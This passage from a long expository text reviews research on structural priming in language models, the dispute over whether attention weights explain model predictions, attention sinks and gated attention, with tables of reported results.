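Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads in large models also match tokens that are similar but not identical. If a text contains "the physician examined", such a head might make "examined" more likely after a later "the doctor". These heads could also help with translation by matching words across languages. Matching similar tokens extends induction to some related words, but it still requires an earlier sequence to copy from, which a single prime such as "airplane" doesn't provide.

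The association between "airplane" and "pilot" must instead come from connection weights that the model learned in training. Attention heads may carry information about "airplane" to the position of the missing word, where MLP layers may turn it into support for "pilot". *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) notes that GPT-3's surprisal is lower for words that are similar to their context, with correlations of −0.46 and −0.61 depending on the measure of similarity, but that there is no direct evidence that similarity plays a causal role in the predictions. Writers tend to use related words together, so a model that predicts text well would show this correlation however it made its predictions.

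The experiments on BERT avoid this problem by changing only the prime, and they show that the prime affects the prediction. To find which attention heads contribute to this effect, researchers could run a model on the sentence with "table", replace one head's output with its output from the sentence with "airplane", and see whether "pilot" becomes more likely. If "pilot" became more likely only when the rest of the sentence also suited it, the mechanism would look more like the compound-cue model, in which prime and target are judged together, than like activation spreading from one word to the next.

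## Sentence-structure priming in language models

People repeat sentence structures as well as words. English speakers can describe the same event with "gave the man the book" (the double-object form) or "gave the book to the man" (the prepositional form). In *Syntactic Persistence in Language Production* (1986), the psychologist Kathryn Bock reported that people who have just encountered one form are more likely to use it in their next sentence, even if it describes something else. Psychologists call this structural priming. They also find it in comprehension, where people process a structure more easily the second time.

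Structural priming can occur even when the prime and the target are unrelated in meaning. If "A pilot bought an attorney a pie" makes "The professor sent the band the tea" more likely, the effect must come from something more general than the words in the first sentence. Psychologists take this as evidence that people represent sentence structure separately from vocabulary, and researchers have used the same argument to ask whether language models do too.

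### Structural priming in people

The sentences need not share words, but priming is stronger if they share a verb, an effect psychologists call the lexical boost. In earlier experiments, the verb came directly before the primed structure and the subject was further away, so closeness might have mattered more than grammar. *The lexical boost in structural priming* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed the order of verb and subject. Priming was still stronger when the verb was repeated, but not when the subject was.

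Less common structures prime more strongly than common ones, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect. English speakers use "give" more often in the double-object form ("gave the man the book"), so "gave the book to the man" should have the larger effect on what they say next.

Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, describe two explanations of structural priming. According to the residual activation account, a structure stays active briefly after use, which makes it easier to reuse. According to the implicit learning account, people constantly adjust their long-term expectations about which structures will occur, and adjust them more when a sentence surprises them. Only the second account predicts the inverse frequency effect, because leftover activation doesn't depend on how unexpected the structure was. Both processes could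 operate together.

### Two ways to prime a model

Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen treated priming as learning in a 2019 study of LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They fine-tuned a model on prime sentences, which changed its connection weights, and then measured how much its perplexity on new sentences fell. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. Priming should lower it more for sentences with the primed structure than for sentences with the alternative structure.

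Perplexity can fall further if it starts high, which makes drops hard to compare between sentences. Suppose fine-tuning lowers it from 200 to 180 for one sentence and from 50 to 45 for another. Both fall by 10 percent, but the first drop is four times as large. Prasad and colleagues corrected for this statistically. In *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2022), Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues found that the assumptions behind the correction did not hold in their own data.

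Sinclair and colleagues instead left the weights alone and put the prime directly before the target in the model's context. They defined the priming effect as

$$\text{PE}(X)=\log P(T_X\mid P_X)-\log P(T_X\mid P_Y)$$

where $T_X$ is a target with structure $X$, $P_X$ is a prime with the same structure, and $P_Y$ expresses the content of $P_X$ in the other structure. Because the target is the same both times, its starting probability cancels out.

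The probabilities in this example are invented, but their size is realistic, since the sentences in the study had an average probability of about $10^{-18}$.

| Target | Probability after double-object prime | Probability after prepositional prime | Priming effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-object | $3\times10^{-18}$ | $1\times10^{-18}$ | ln(3/1) = 1.10 |
| Prepositional | $5\times10^{-18}$ | $4\times10^{-18}$ | ln(4/5) = −0.22 |

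The two rows together show that the double-object prime made both targets more likely, including the one that didn't match it. The first row alone would look like clear evidence of structural priming, but Sinclair and colleagues call the combined result biased priming and don't count it as evidence that a model has recognized the shared structure.

### What strengthens priming in GPT-2

Sinclair and colleagues built PrimeLM, a collection of about 1.3 million prime-target pairs generated from templates, to test models on a large scale. It covers active and passive sentences as well as the two forms used with "give" and similar verbs. In the core part, the nouns and verbs in the prime are unrelated to those in the target. Prepositional pairs also use different prepositions, as in "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" followed by "The professor sent the tea to the band".

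Most of the 11 transformers showed some priming for most structures, but only the two largest GPT-2 models showed it for all four. In GPT-2 Large, the target was more likely after a matching prime than after a non-matching one in 65 percent of prepositional pairs, 72 percent of double-object pairs, 61 percent of active pairs and 81 percent of passive pairs. Chance would be 50 percent.

Further tests on GPT-2 Large showed several similarities to priming in people. Priming was stronger when the verbs or nouns in the two sentences were similar in meaning, and repeating the verb strengthened it more than repeating the nouns. Filler sentences such as "you might come" between prime and target weakened it. Priming grew steadily as the number of matching primes rose from one to five, but the comparison was always with a single non-matching prime, so some of the growth could come from seeing more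 short, simple sentences of any structure.

Two results were less humanlike. For active and double-object targets, repeating function words such as "the" and "was" gave the largest boost, while research on people suggests that function words do not drive structural priming. Priming in GPT-2 Large also depended more on meaning than it does in people, who are primed about as well by nonsense such as "the waitress brunks the book to the monk" as by normal sentences. When Sinclair and colleagues used implausible primes like "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", the effect became negative for active and prepositional targets, and shrank but stayed positive for passive and double-object targets.

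### Where in the sentence priming appears

In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) extended the tests to larger models, including 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. Priming was even more lopsided in these models than in GPT-2 Large. The effects for double-object and prepositional targets correlated at −0.72 to −0.77, and only 26 to 38 percent of items showed priming in both directions.

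Much of the negative correlation between the two priming effects comes from how they are measured. The targets "The girl gave the boy the ball" and "The girl gave the ball to the boy" begin with the same four words. If a double-object prime makes those words more likely than a prepositional prime does, it raises the measured effect for the first target and lowers it equally for the second. Suppose the shared opening contributes 0.4 to the double-object effect and −0.4 to the prepositional one. If the rest of each sentence contributes 0.3, the totals are 0.7 and −0.1, even though both targets show priming after they diverge. When Jumelet and colleagues counted only the words after the shared opening, the correlation in the chat version of Llama 2 weakened from −0.76 to −0.52.

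The clearest priming in both directions appeared at the start of the second noun phrase, where one target has "to" and the other has "the". People show priming earlier. After "gave the", a double-object prime should already lead a reader to expect a recipient such as "boy" rather than a gift such as "ball". The models showed this effect consistently only when the prime and target shared a verb.

Repeated function words are a particular problem for the measure. A content word that occurs in both versions of the prime can't produce a priming effect just by being repeated, whereas "to" occurs only in the prepositional prime, so a model that tends to repeat "to" will seem to show priming for the prepositional structure. "The" occurs in both versions, but it directly follows a noun only in the double-object version, as in "the boy the ball". A model could reuse this combination without representing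 the rest of the sentence. The core pairs avoid this problem for exact words, but they still share a sequence of word types.

### The inverse frequency effect in models

Jumelet and colleagues then tested whether the factors that predict priming in people also predict it in models. They fitted a regression to 30,000 items for each structure. Shared verbs, prepositions and determiners were among the strongest predictors. Similar nouns had a consistent but weaker effect. Together, the factors explained about a quarter of the variation in priming.

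The regression also showed an inverse frequency effect. Primes with higher surprisal had a stronger influence, and verbs that usually take the prepositional form primed the double-object form more strongly. This could explain why people usually show stronger priming for the prepositional form, while models show it for the double-object form. Some studies find that American English speakers use the double-object form about twice as often as the prepositional form, while the models preferred the prepositional form for most verbs in PrimeLM. In both cases, the less expected structure may have the stronger priming effect.

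The models' preference may partly come from the test sentences. PrimeLM uses full nouns such as "the judge" as recipients, although pronouns are more common in ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues replaced these nouns with pronouns, the models preferred the double-object form instead, as in "gave him a book".

Zhou and colleagues used the inverse frequency effect to test whether a model learns from errors while it reads a prompt. They calculated how strongly a model favors the prepositional form of a target:

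$$\frac{P(\text{prepositional})}{P(\text{prepositional})+P(\text{double-object})}$$

They plotted this share against the prime verb's own preference for the prepositional form. The inverse frequency effect predicts that the share falls as this preference grows. The more a verb favors the prepositional form, the more surprising it is in a double-object prime, which should push the model harder toward the double-object form. The same verb is less surprising in a prepositional prime, which should push the model less toward the prepositional form.

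Fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on a single prime sentence produced negative slopes, as expected, because larger errors cause larger weight changes. When the prime was in the context instead, none of the three GPT-2 sizes showed a reliable effect, and the Llama 2 models showed one only in some conditions. The GPT-3 model showed the effect for both kinds of prime, but clearly only when the recipients were pronouns. With pronoun recipients, the slope was −0.078, so the share would fall by 8 percentage points between a verb that never takes the prepositional form and one that always does. The structure of the prime had a larger effect, since the share was 18 points higher after a prepositional prime than after a double-object one at any given verb preference.

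Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger models implicitly compute an error signal as they process text. Their argument assumes that only learning from errors can produce the inverse frequency effect. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that people's own learning may leave this pattern in the text they write, and that a model trained on that text could reproduce it. The effect could also arise if a model infers a writer's habits, since an unusual choice of structure reveals more about those habits than a usual one. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to control the training text, for instance by removing the pattern and checking whether the effect disappears.

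### Priming in sentences that models write

The experiments so far measure the probability a model assigns to a fixed sentence. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair instead let seven base models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters finish sentences such as "The student sent the ...". The models could write anything, and many completions used neither structure. A BERT-based classifier sorted the completions by structure. The table gives simple averages across the seven models.

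| Text before the unfinished sentence | Double-object completions | Prepositional completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Sentence with neither structure | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| Unrelated prepositional prime | 4.3% | 27.3% |
| Unrelated double-object prime | 9.0% | 19.9% |
| Matching prime, with a person carried over | 21.2% | 33.3% |

All seven models produced each structure significantly more often after a matching prime than after a non-matching one. But even a double-object prime raised the rate of prepositional completions from 9 to 20 percent, more than half the increase from a prepositional prime. Both structures describe someone giving or sending something to someone, so part of the increase may come from repeating the kind of event rather than the grammar.

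Counting only completions with one of the two structures largely removes this general increase. In the table's averages, the double-object form made up 22 percent of these completions without a prime, 14 percent after a prepositional prime and 31 percent after a double-object prime. This is good evidence that the primes affected the choice between structures. The two shifts are almost the same size, so there is no sign of an inverse frequency effect here. Pucci and colleagues see one in the relative increases, because compared with a non-matching prime, a matching prime roughly doubled the double-object rate but raised the prepositional rate by about a third. In percentage points, however, the prepositional rate rose more.

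In the last row of the table, the new sentence began with a person from the prime. For example, a prime that ended in "gave a toy to a man" might precede "The man sent the ...". Connecting the sentences this way increased double-object completions in every model, and by more than it increased prepositional ones. The new sentence also repeated a noun from the prime, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a connected story from that of a repeated word.

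The classifier is a source of uncertainty. It was 86 to 90 percent accurate on hand-labeled completions, but it missed 35 to 42 percent of the double-object sentences. For EuroLLM-1.7B, half of the sentences it labeled prepositional were not. In 2,700 hand-labeled completions from three models, matching completions were more common after prepositional primes than with no prime, rising from 6 to 15 percent, 11 to 19 percent and 6 to 22 percent. Only the last increase was statistically significant. Double-object completions rose by 1 or 2 points after unrelated primes, which could easily be chance. Weaker results are likely in a smaller sample, but the evidence for double-object priming still depends on an imperfect classifier.

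### Abstract structure or familiar patterns?

The best evidence that models represent abstract structure is that priming occurs without shared words. According to Jumelet and colleagues, other researchers have also found priming across languages, where exact repetition is less likely to help. Copying a fixed sequence of word types can't fully explain priming either. When Sinclair and colleagues lengthened some noun phrases, such as by changing "the tea" to "the awful tea from Spain", the priming effect remained positive, although it weakened in several conditions. In the production experiment, only 37 percent of matching double-object completions and 26 percent of matching prepositional ones were the same length as their prime.

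These results are compatible with fairly modest knowledge of grammar. A model might have learned that two noun phrases can be adjacent or separated by "to" or "for", and assign a higher probability to the pattern that appeared earlier. This is more abstract than repeating words, but it doesn't require a representation of the whole sentence. Induction heads could contribute if they match words by grammatical type as well as by identity. This account would fit the finding that balanced priming appears mainly at the second noun phrase.

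Repeated words affect models more than an account based only on abstract syntax would predict. Pucci and colleagues found that completions with the primed structure also shared more words with the prime. Some of this overlap is inevitable, since two prepositional sentences will often both contain "to". They also cite *Structural Priming in Humans and Large Language Models*, a 2026 study by Sinclair and others, which found that models predict human priming less well when prime and target share function words. We would expect this if models respond to these words and people largely ignore them.

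Models therefore seem to represent some structure independently of particular words, but their priming reflects both this structure and more local repetition. A large priming effect is weak evidence of abstract syntax unless the experiment controls for function words, which are easy to overlook because they carry little meaning.

### Context, weights and the two human accounts

Putting a prime in the context resembles residual activation because the connection weights don't change, and the prime has no effect once its text is removed. Fine-tuning resembles implicit learning because it changes the weights in response to errors, and those changes remain after the prime is gone. Fine-tuning produced structural priming in LSTMs, but Zhou and colleagues found none when they put the prime in an LSTM's context.

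The inverse frequency effect complicates this comparison because larger transformers can show it without any change in weights. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, looked for the cause inside Llama models. They gave Llama-2-13B a series of sentences with the same verb and structure and recorded the vector for its internal state at the verb of the last sentence. They averaged the vectors from ten series and added the average to the residual stream at the verb of a new sentence that had no prime.

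From layer 15 of 40 onward, adding the vector was enough to produce structural priming. Vectors from prepositional primes made the prepositional form more likely for all 22 verbs, and vectors from double-object primes made it less likely. Vectors from layer 10 did not reliably produce these effects. There was no inverse frequency effect. Verbs that favor the prepositional form pushed the model further toward that form, the opposite of what the effect predicts.

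The researchers compared the added vector to residual activation and suggested that the error-driven part of priming needs a more complex mechanism. They also found a direction in the vectors that combined the verb's preference with the structure of the prime, much as an error signal would. Changing the vectors along this direction shifted the model's choices in the predicted way, so the information was available even though adding the vector didn't produce the effect.

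There may be a simpler reason for the missing effect. The researchers recorded the vector at the same verb that appeared in the primes, so the vector probably also reflected the model's usual predictions after that verb. Adding it to another sentence could carry over those predictions and hide an inverse frequency effect. Subtracting the vector for the same verb without a prime would help test this. The researchers caution that vectors from other positions in the sentence might give different results.

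Human priming also seems to depend less on access to the prime than priming in transformers does. Ferreira and colleagues reported in 2008 that patients with impaired explicit memory of the prime sentences still showed structural priming. A prime can influence a transformer with fixed weights only through its context. In-context priming may therefore follow a rule similar to that of human implicit learning while lacking its most important property, a lasting change in what the learner expects.

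Priming may also have different causes in people and language models. In people, it may occur because a recent structure is easier to reuse, or because they learn what others are likely to say. Language models could acquire it more directly, since they are trained to predict text in which people often repeat structures. Consistent with this, Sinclair and colleagues found no notable in-context priming in two LSTMs trained on sentences in shuffled order. They did not compare these with an LSTM trained on connected text, so the network's design could also explain the result.

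## Whether attention weights show what a model uses

Most experiments on priming judge a model by the words it predicts. Attention weights seem to offer a more direct view of how the model arrives at them. But if an attention head gives "nurse" a weight of 0.7 just before the model predicts "doctor", the weight alone doesn't establish that the prediction depends on "nurse". Researchers often present heatmaps as if it did, with the most heavily weighted words in the darkest colors.

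Attention weights show what a model uses only if its prediction depends on the heavily weighted words. The weights could follow something meaningful, such as grammar, and still have little effect on the output.

### Heads in BERT that follow grammar

Attention weights in BERT follow grammar to some extent. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined all 144 attention heads in one version of the model. For each word, they took the other word that received the most weight as the head's prediction. They checked these predictions against linguists' annotations of sentences from the Wall Street Journal. For comparison, they also tested a rule that always picked the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

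| Relation | Example | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | "the" and "dog" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | "ball" and "threw" | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | "was" and "stolen" | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and its object | "in" and "garden" | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | "dog" and "barked" | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun and noun it modifies | "stock" and "market" | 70.4% | 70.2% |
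| All relations together | | 34.5% | 26.3% |

These results are striking because BERT was trained only to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one passage followed another. But no single head captured grammar as a whole, and for some relations the best head was hardly better than a guess based on the distance between words. Another head linked expressions that refer to the same thing, such as a name and a later pronoun, with 65 percent accuracy, close to the 69 percent of a simple system with hand-written rules.

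BERT's input includes a separator token at the end of each passage. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received more than half of the attention weight, although two separators among 128 tokens would get only 1.6 percent if the weight were spread evenly.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to a separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. The head that links direct objects to verbs, for instance, mostly attended to the separator when the current word was not a noun. The separators didn't seem to be collecting a summary of the passage for other heads to use, because they gave more than 90 percent of their attention weight to themselves and each other. From layer 5 onward, small changes in the weight on separators had very little effect on BERT's predictions, even though separators were often the tokens with the most attention.

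### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the use of heatmaps directly. Most of their models were bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text in both directions, rather than transformers. A single attention step then averaged the vectors of all the words, and a final layer used the average to classify the text.

If attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. Two such measures are the gradient, which indicates how much the output would change if the word's input changed slightly, and the change in the output after deleting the word. Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention weight with the rankings by these two measures. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite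 orders. A tau of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 percent of pairs.

The correlation between attention weights and gradients was about 0.37 for movie reviews and only 0.08 to 0.13 for telling posts about hockey from posts about baseball. Gradients and deletion usually agreed more with each other than with attention. When the researchers replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that handled each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 in the classification tasks.

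Given this contrast, the likely cause is that an LSTM's vector at "waste" also contains information about the words around it, so a large weight there isn't a weight on "waste" alone. Transformers have the same problem because, beyond the first layer, each token's residual stream contains information that earlier attention heads brought from other tokens.

Jain and Wallace also tested whether changing the weights would change the prediction. They first shuffled the weights at random, which often barely changed the output, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was essentially the same. The search found very different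 weights for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was medical records that the model classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few telling words determined the prediction.

### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, were convinced by the correlations but not by the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned along with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and picked new weights separately for each text, which made their task much too easy. Suppose three words push a classifier toward "positive" by 3, 1 and 2. Splitting the weight equally between the first two words gives an average of 2, and so does putting all the weight on the third. The average movie review in the study had 179 words, which allows far more combinations.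 Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest was to force all the weights to be equal and see whether the model got worse. On two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped these datasets because shuffling the weights could hardly matter for models that didn't need them.

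The second test measured how much attention weights vary between training runs of the same model. Eight runs from different random starting points gave similar weights for short sentences from movie reviews. But the weights varied widely for records of patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records are less impressive.

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the trained attention weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. If the weights marked important words, they should help this network too. For the fourth test, they trained a complete model to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights, rather than picking weights separately for each text. This worked, but the weights could not differ as much as in the original search without changing the predictions. They also gave this model's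 weights to the simpler network. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anemia | Movie sentences | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights on all four datasets, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. The imitator's weights matched the original weights only on the anemia dataset, and on the movie datasets they did worse than equal weights.

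Both papers are right about somewhat different claims. Attention weights can help identify important words, as Wiegreffe and Pinter found. But a model can reach the same prediction with quite different weights, so a heatmap of the weights doesn't establish why it made that prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this and distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes what the model did.

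Later researchers tried to make attention weights more faithful, for example by training them to be sparse. *Order in the Court* (2021), a survey of explanation methods, also mentions a more skeptical response from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone needed attention weights to measure importance when other measures already existed.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

A transformer's attention head adds up vectors, so the effect of a weight depends on the vector it multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head for token $i$ as

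$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is that token's value vector after the head's final matrix. The size of token $j$'s contribution is the length of $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$. With the attention weights from the earlier softmax example, the token with the largest weight can easily make the smallest contribution.

| Attention weight | Length of vector | Size of contribution |
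|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| 0.24 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

Kobayashi and colleagues measured contributions in BERT and found that the separators added little despite their large weights. Heads that gave separators more weight tended to give them shorter vectors (a correlation of −0.69), so the two effects largely canceled out. This supports the no-op interpretation.

BERT also seems to discount common words through the length of their vectors rather than through their attention weights. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but a word's average weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06), so a heatmap of the weights would not show the discounting. In a German-to-English translation model, the size of the contributions matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did.

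Length is still an imperfect measure of influence, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel, and later layers may not use what a head adds. To find out whether a contribution affects the prediction, researchers have to change it and run the rest of the model.

### Attention sinks

GPT-type models often give large weights to the first token of a text, much as BERT does to its separators. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured how many heads in three Llama 3.1 models gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. The share was 46 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78 percent in the 405-billion-parameter model.

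The first token is usually a marker for the beginning of the text. It is the same for every text and can't receive information from later tokens, so it carries no information about what follows. Sinks also appear when the text is a sequence of random tokens, according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026). The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists examples outside GPT-type models, including BERT, models that process images and models that combine images with text.

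The first token gets high attention scores despite having little content. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys are unusually short but point in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries. A dot product is the product of two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For a query of length 10, a key of length 2 with a cosine of 0.9 gives a score of 18, while a key of length 6 with a cosine of 0.1 gives 6. The first token's value vectors are also short, so a head that attends mostly to that token adds little to the residual stream.

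### Why heads need somewhere to put their weight

The usual explanation for sinks is that softmax weights have to add up to 1. A head that attends to apostrophes might process a text of 100 tokens that contains none. If every token scores 0, each gets a weight of 0.01, and the head adds an average of 100 irrelevant value vectors. If the first token scores 8 instead, it gets 97 percent of the weight, and if its value vector is short, the head adds almost nothing.

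Barbero and colleagues describe a real head like this in Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to an apostrophe when the previous token is one, and otherwise to the first token. The first token has the shortest value vector, and the apostrophe has the longest.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax makes sinks unavoidable in a simplified version of this situation. The model has to output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. The first token has no content, and the content of the others is random. A one-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention weight on the first token wherever there is no trigger.

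The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the head puts a noticeable share of its weight on ordinary tokens when there is no trigger. To output zero, it must then convert their content to value vectors close to zero. But it uses the same conversion when the trigger appears, so it can't output the tokens' average then. The head must therefore give ordinary tokens almost no weight until the trigger appears.

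In models with several layers, at least one layer must have a sink at some position. A version of attention without softmax, whose weights can all be zero, can solve the task without a sink. Experiments on small trained models agreed with both results. The theorem covers only this task, but the task closely resembles what heads that are active only in certain contexts do.

Barbero and colleagues add a reason why heads would so often need to do nothing. Attention averages information from different tokens, and too much averaging makes the tokens hard to tell apart. If two tokens are represented by the numbers 0 and 10, and each layer moves each token 30 percent of the way toward the other, the gap shrinks to 4 after one layer and 0.64 after three. At 2 percent, the gap is still 8.8 after three layers. Sinks slow this mixing because a head that attends to the first token takes little from the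 rest.

To test this, the researchers changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model's representations when they removed the beginning-of-text marker. They also trained small models with different context lengths on the same total amount of text. Sinks were almost absent with a context of 128 tokens and much more common with longer ones, as expected if longer contexts cause more mixing.

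However, removing the marker can also make a model much worse at prediction. In one small model that was always trained with the marker, removing it eliminated the sinks but raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. A model impaired this way may behave differently for many reasons besides increased mixing. The comparison of context lengths is better evidence because each model was tested under the conditions it was trained for.

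### Gated attention and the comparison with people

If heads use sinks to do nothing, they should stop using them once they have another way to do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, provided one by multiplying each head's output by a gate:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Here $Y$ is the head's output, $X$ is the current token's vector, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The function $\sigma$ turns each entry of the product of $X$ and $W_\theta$ into a gate, a number between 0 and 1. A gate of 0.1 leaves a tenth of the output, so a head can contribute almost nothing regardless of its attention weights.

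The researchers trained models with 15 billion parameters, with and without gates. Their variations on the gate are especially informative.

| Version | Average gate value | Weight on first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7% |
| Separate gate for each entry of a head's output | 0.12 | 4.8% |
| One gate value per head | 0.17 | 7.3% |
| Same gate for all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% |
| Gate that ignores the current token | 0.34 | 36.4% |
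| Gate that cannot fall below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% |

Sinks nearly disappeared when a gate let each head shut off its output depending on the current token. They returned almost in full when the gate had to let at least half of the output through. This is strong evidence that sinks in these models are mainly a way to suppress a head's output. The result also fits the account based on mixing, since a gate, like a sink, can limit mixing.

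Very large activations may contribute to sinks but don't seem to be necessary for them. In Llama-2-7B, the first token's vector becomes extremely long at the same layer where the sink appears, so *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* treats the long vector as a trigger. But when Qiu and colleagues gated the value vectors instead of the output, the largest activations fell from about 1,050 to 125, while the first token still received 30 percent of the attention weight.

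Gating also improved the models slightly, raising the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. On long texts, the smaller gated models did about as well as ungated ones up to the length they had been trained on. When the researchers extended the context to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Sinks therefore seem to do little harm in ordinary use, though models that rely on them may adapt less well to longer texts.

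The attention weights in a softmax head must always sum to 1, even when no token is relevant. Human attention has no such requirement. The limited capacity that Broadbent described sets only a maximum, so a listener who hears nothing of interest doesn't have to concentrate on a meaningless sound. A weight of 0.97 on the first token is therefore not comparable to a person staring at the first word on a page.

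Gated heads are a little more like people because they control where to attend separately from how much to take in. But the gate doesn't save any work, because the head computes its full weighted average before scaling it down. Limited processing capacity therefore can't be the reason for this kind of selection.

### Moving attention and watching the predictions

The early dispute concerned LSTM classifiers. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, extended it in July to GPT-2, OPT and Llama models. They asked whether function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) help a model retain earlier context, and whether increasing attention to these tokens would help it retain more. They added a constant to every function token's attention score before softmax, in every head and layer.

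With the largest constant, 2, the average attention weight on function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 3.2 1B. Dangal and Shakya highlight these as increases of 16 and 24 percent, but the absolute increases are only 0.0018 and 0.0027, on a scale where all the attention weights from one token sum to 1.

The effects on behavior were small or inconsistent. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. The larger Llama model got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention weights mostly reflect a model's processing without causing it.

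This is reasonable evidence that drawing more attention to function tokens in general doesn't help, but it doesn't settle whether attention weights matter. The intervention treated all heads alike, including those where function tokens weren't useful, so benefits in some heads could have offset harm in others. Attention also rose less than expected. If function tokens held 40 percent of a head's weight, adding 2 to their scores should raise their share to 83 percent. The researchers acknowledge that they confirmed the rise only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 or more.

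A second experiment supports their conclusion less than they suggest. They gave the models four facts about people with invented names and tested whether each model ranked the right name above the other three. They report that a model's loss of attention with distance did not predict its performance. But at a distance of 80 tokens, the models' order of performance was exactly what one would expect if loss of attention did predict it.

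| Model | Fall in attention weight between 5 and 80 tokens | Right name ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 58.5% |
| GPT-2 | 92% | 10% |

Three models are too few to establish a relationship, especially since GPT-2 is about a tenth the size of the other two. The results within each model are better evidence for Dangal and Shakya's claim. OPT-1.3B found the right name only 36 percent of the time at a distance of 10 tokens, so it did better where the average attention weight was lower. The spacing between the facts also changed, which could explain part of the improvement.

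Inserting commas between neighboring content words had a clearer effect than shifting attention. It disrupted GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random content words did, and in the larger Llama model it raised the correct word's rank. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a function token is useful because of the information its vector has gathered rather than how much attention it receives. But the random words also went into random positions, so the position of the commas may have mattered as much as the commas themselves.

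### Testing what a head does

Ablation, or removing selected heads, is a more selective test than shifting attention in every head at once. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how models with 14 million and 410 million parameters work out the meaning of ambiguous words. Removing heads linked to this ability reduced it more, on average, than removing comparison heads. In both models, the difference first became clear after about 1,000 training steps, around the time the heads began to specialize. In this case, attention patterns did help identify heads that the models use.

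Showing that a head matters doesn't show what it does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, points out that researchers often assign a head a role when removing it damages a task, a probe can read information about the task from it, and restoring its activation repairs the damage. Quirke added a stricter test. If a head carries the instruction to add, moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

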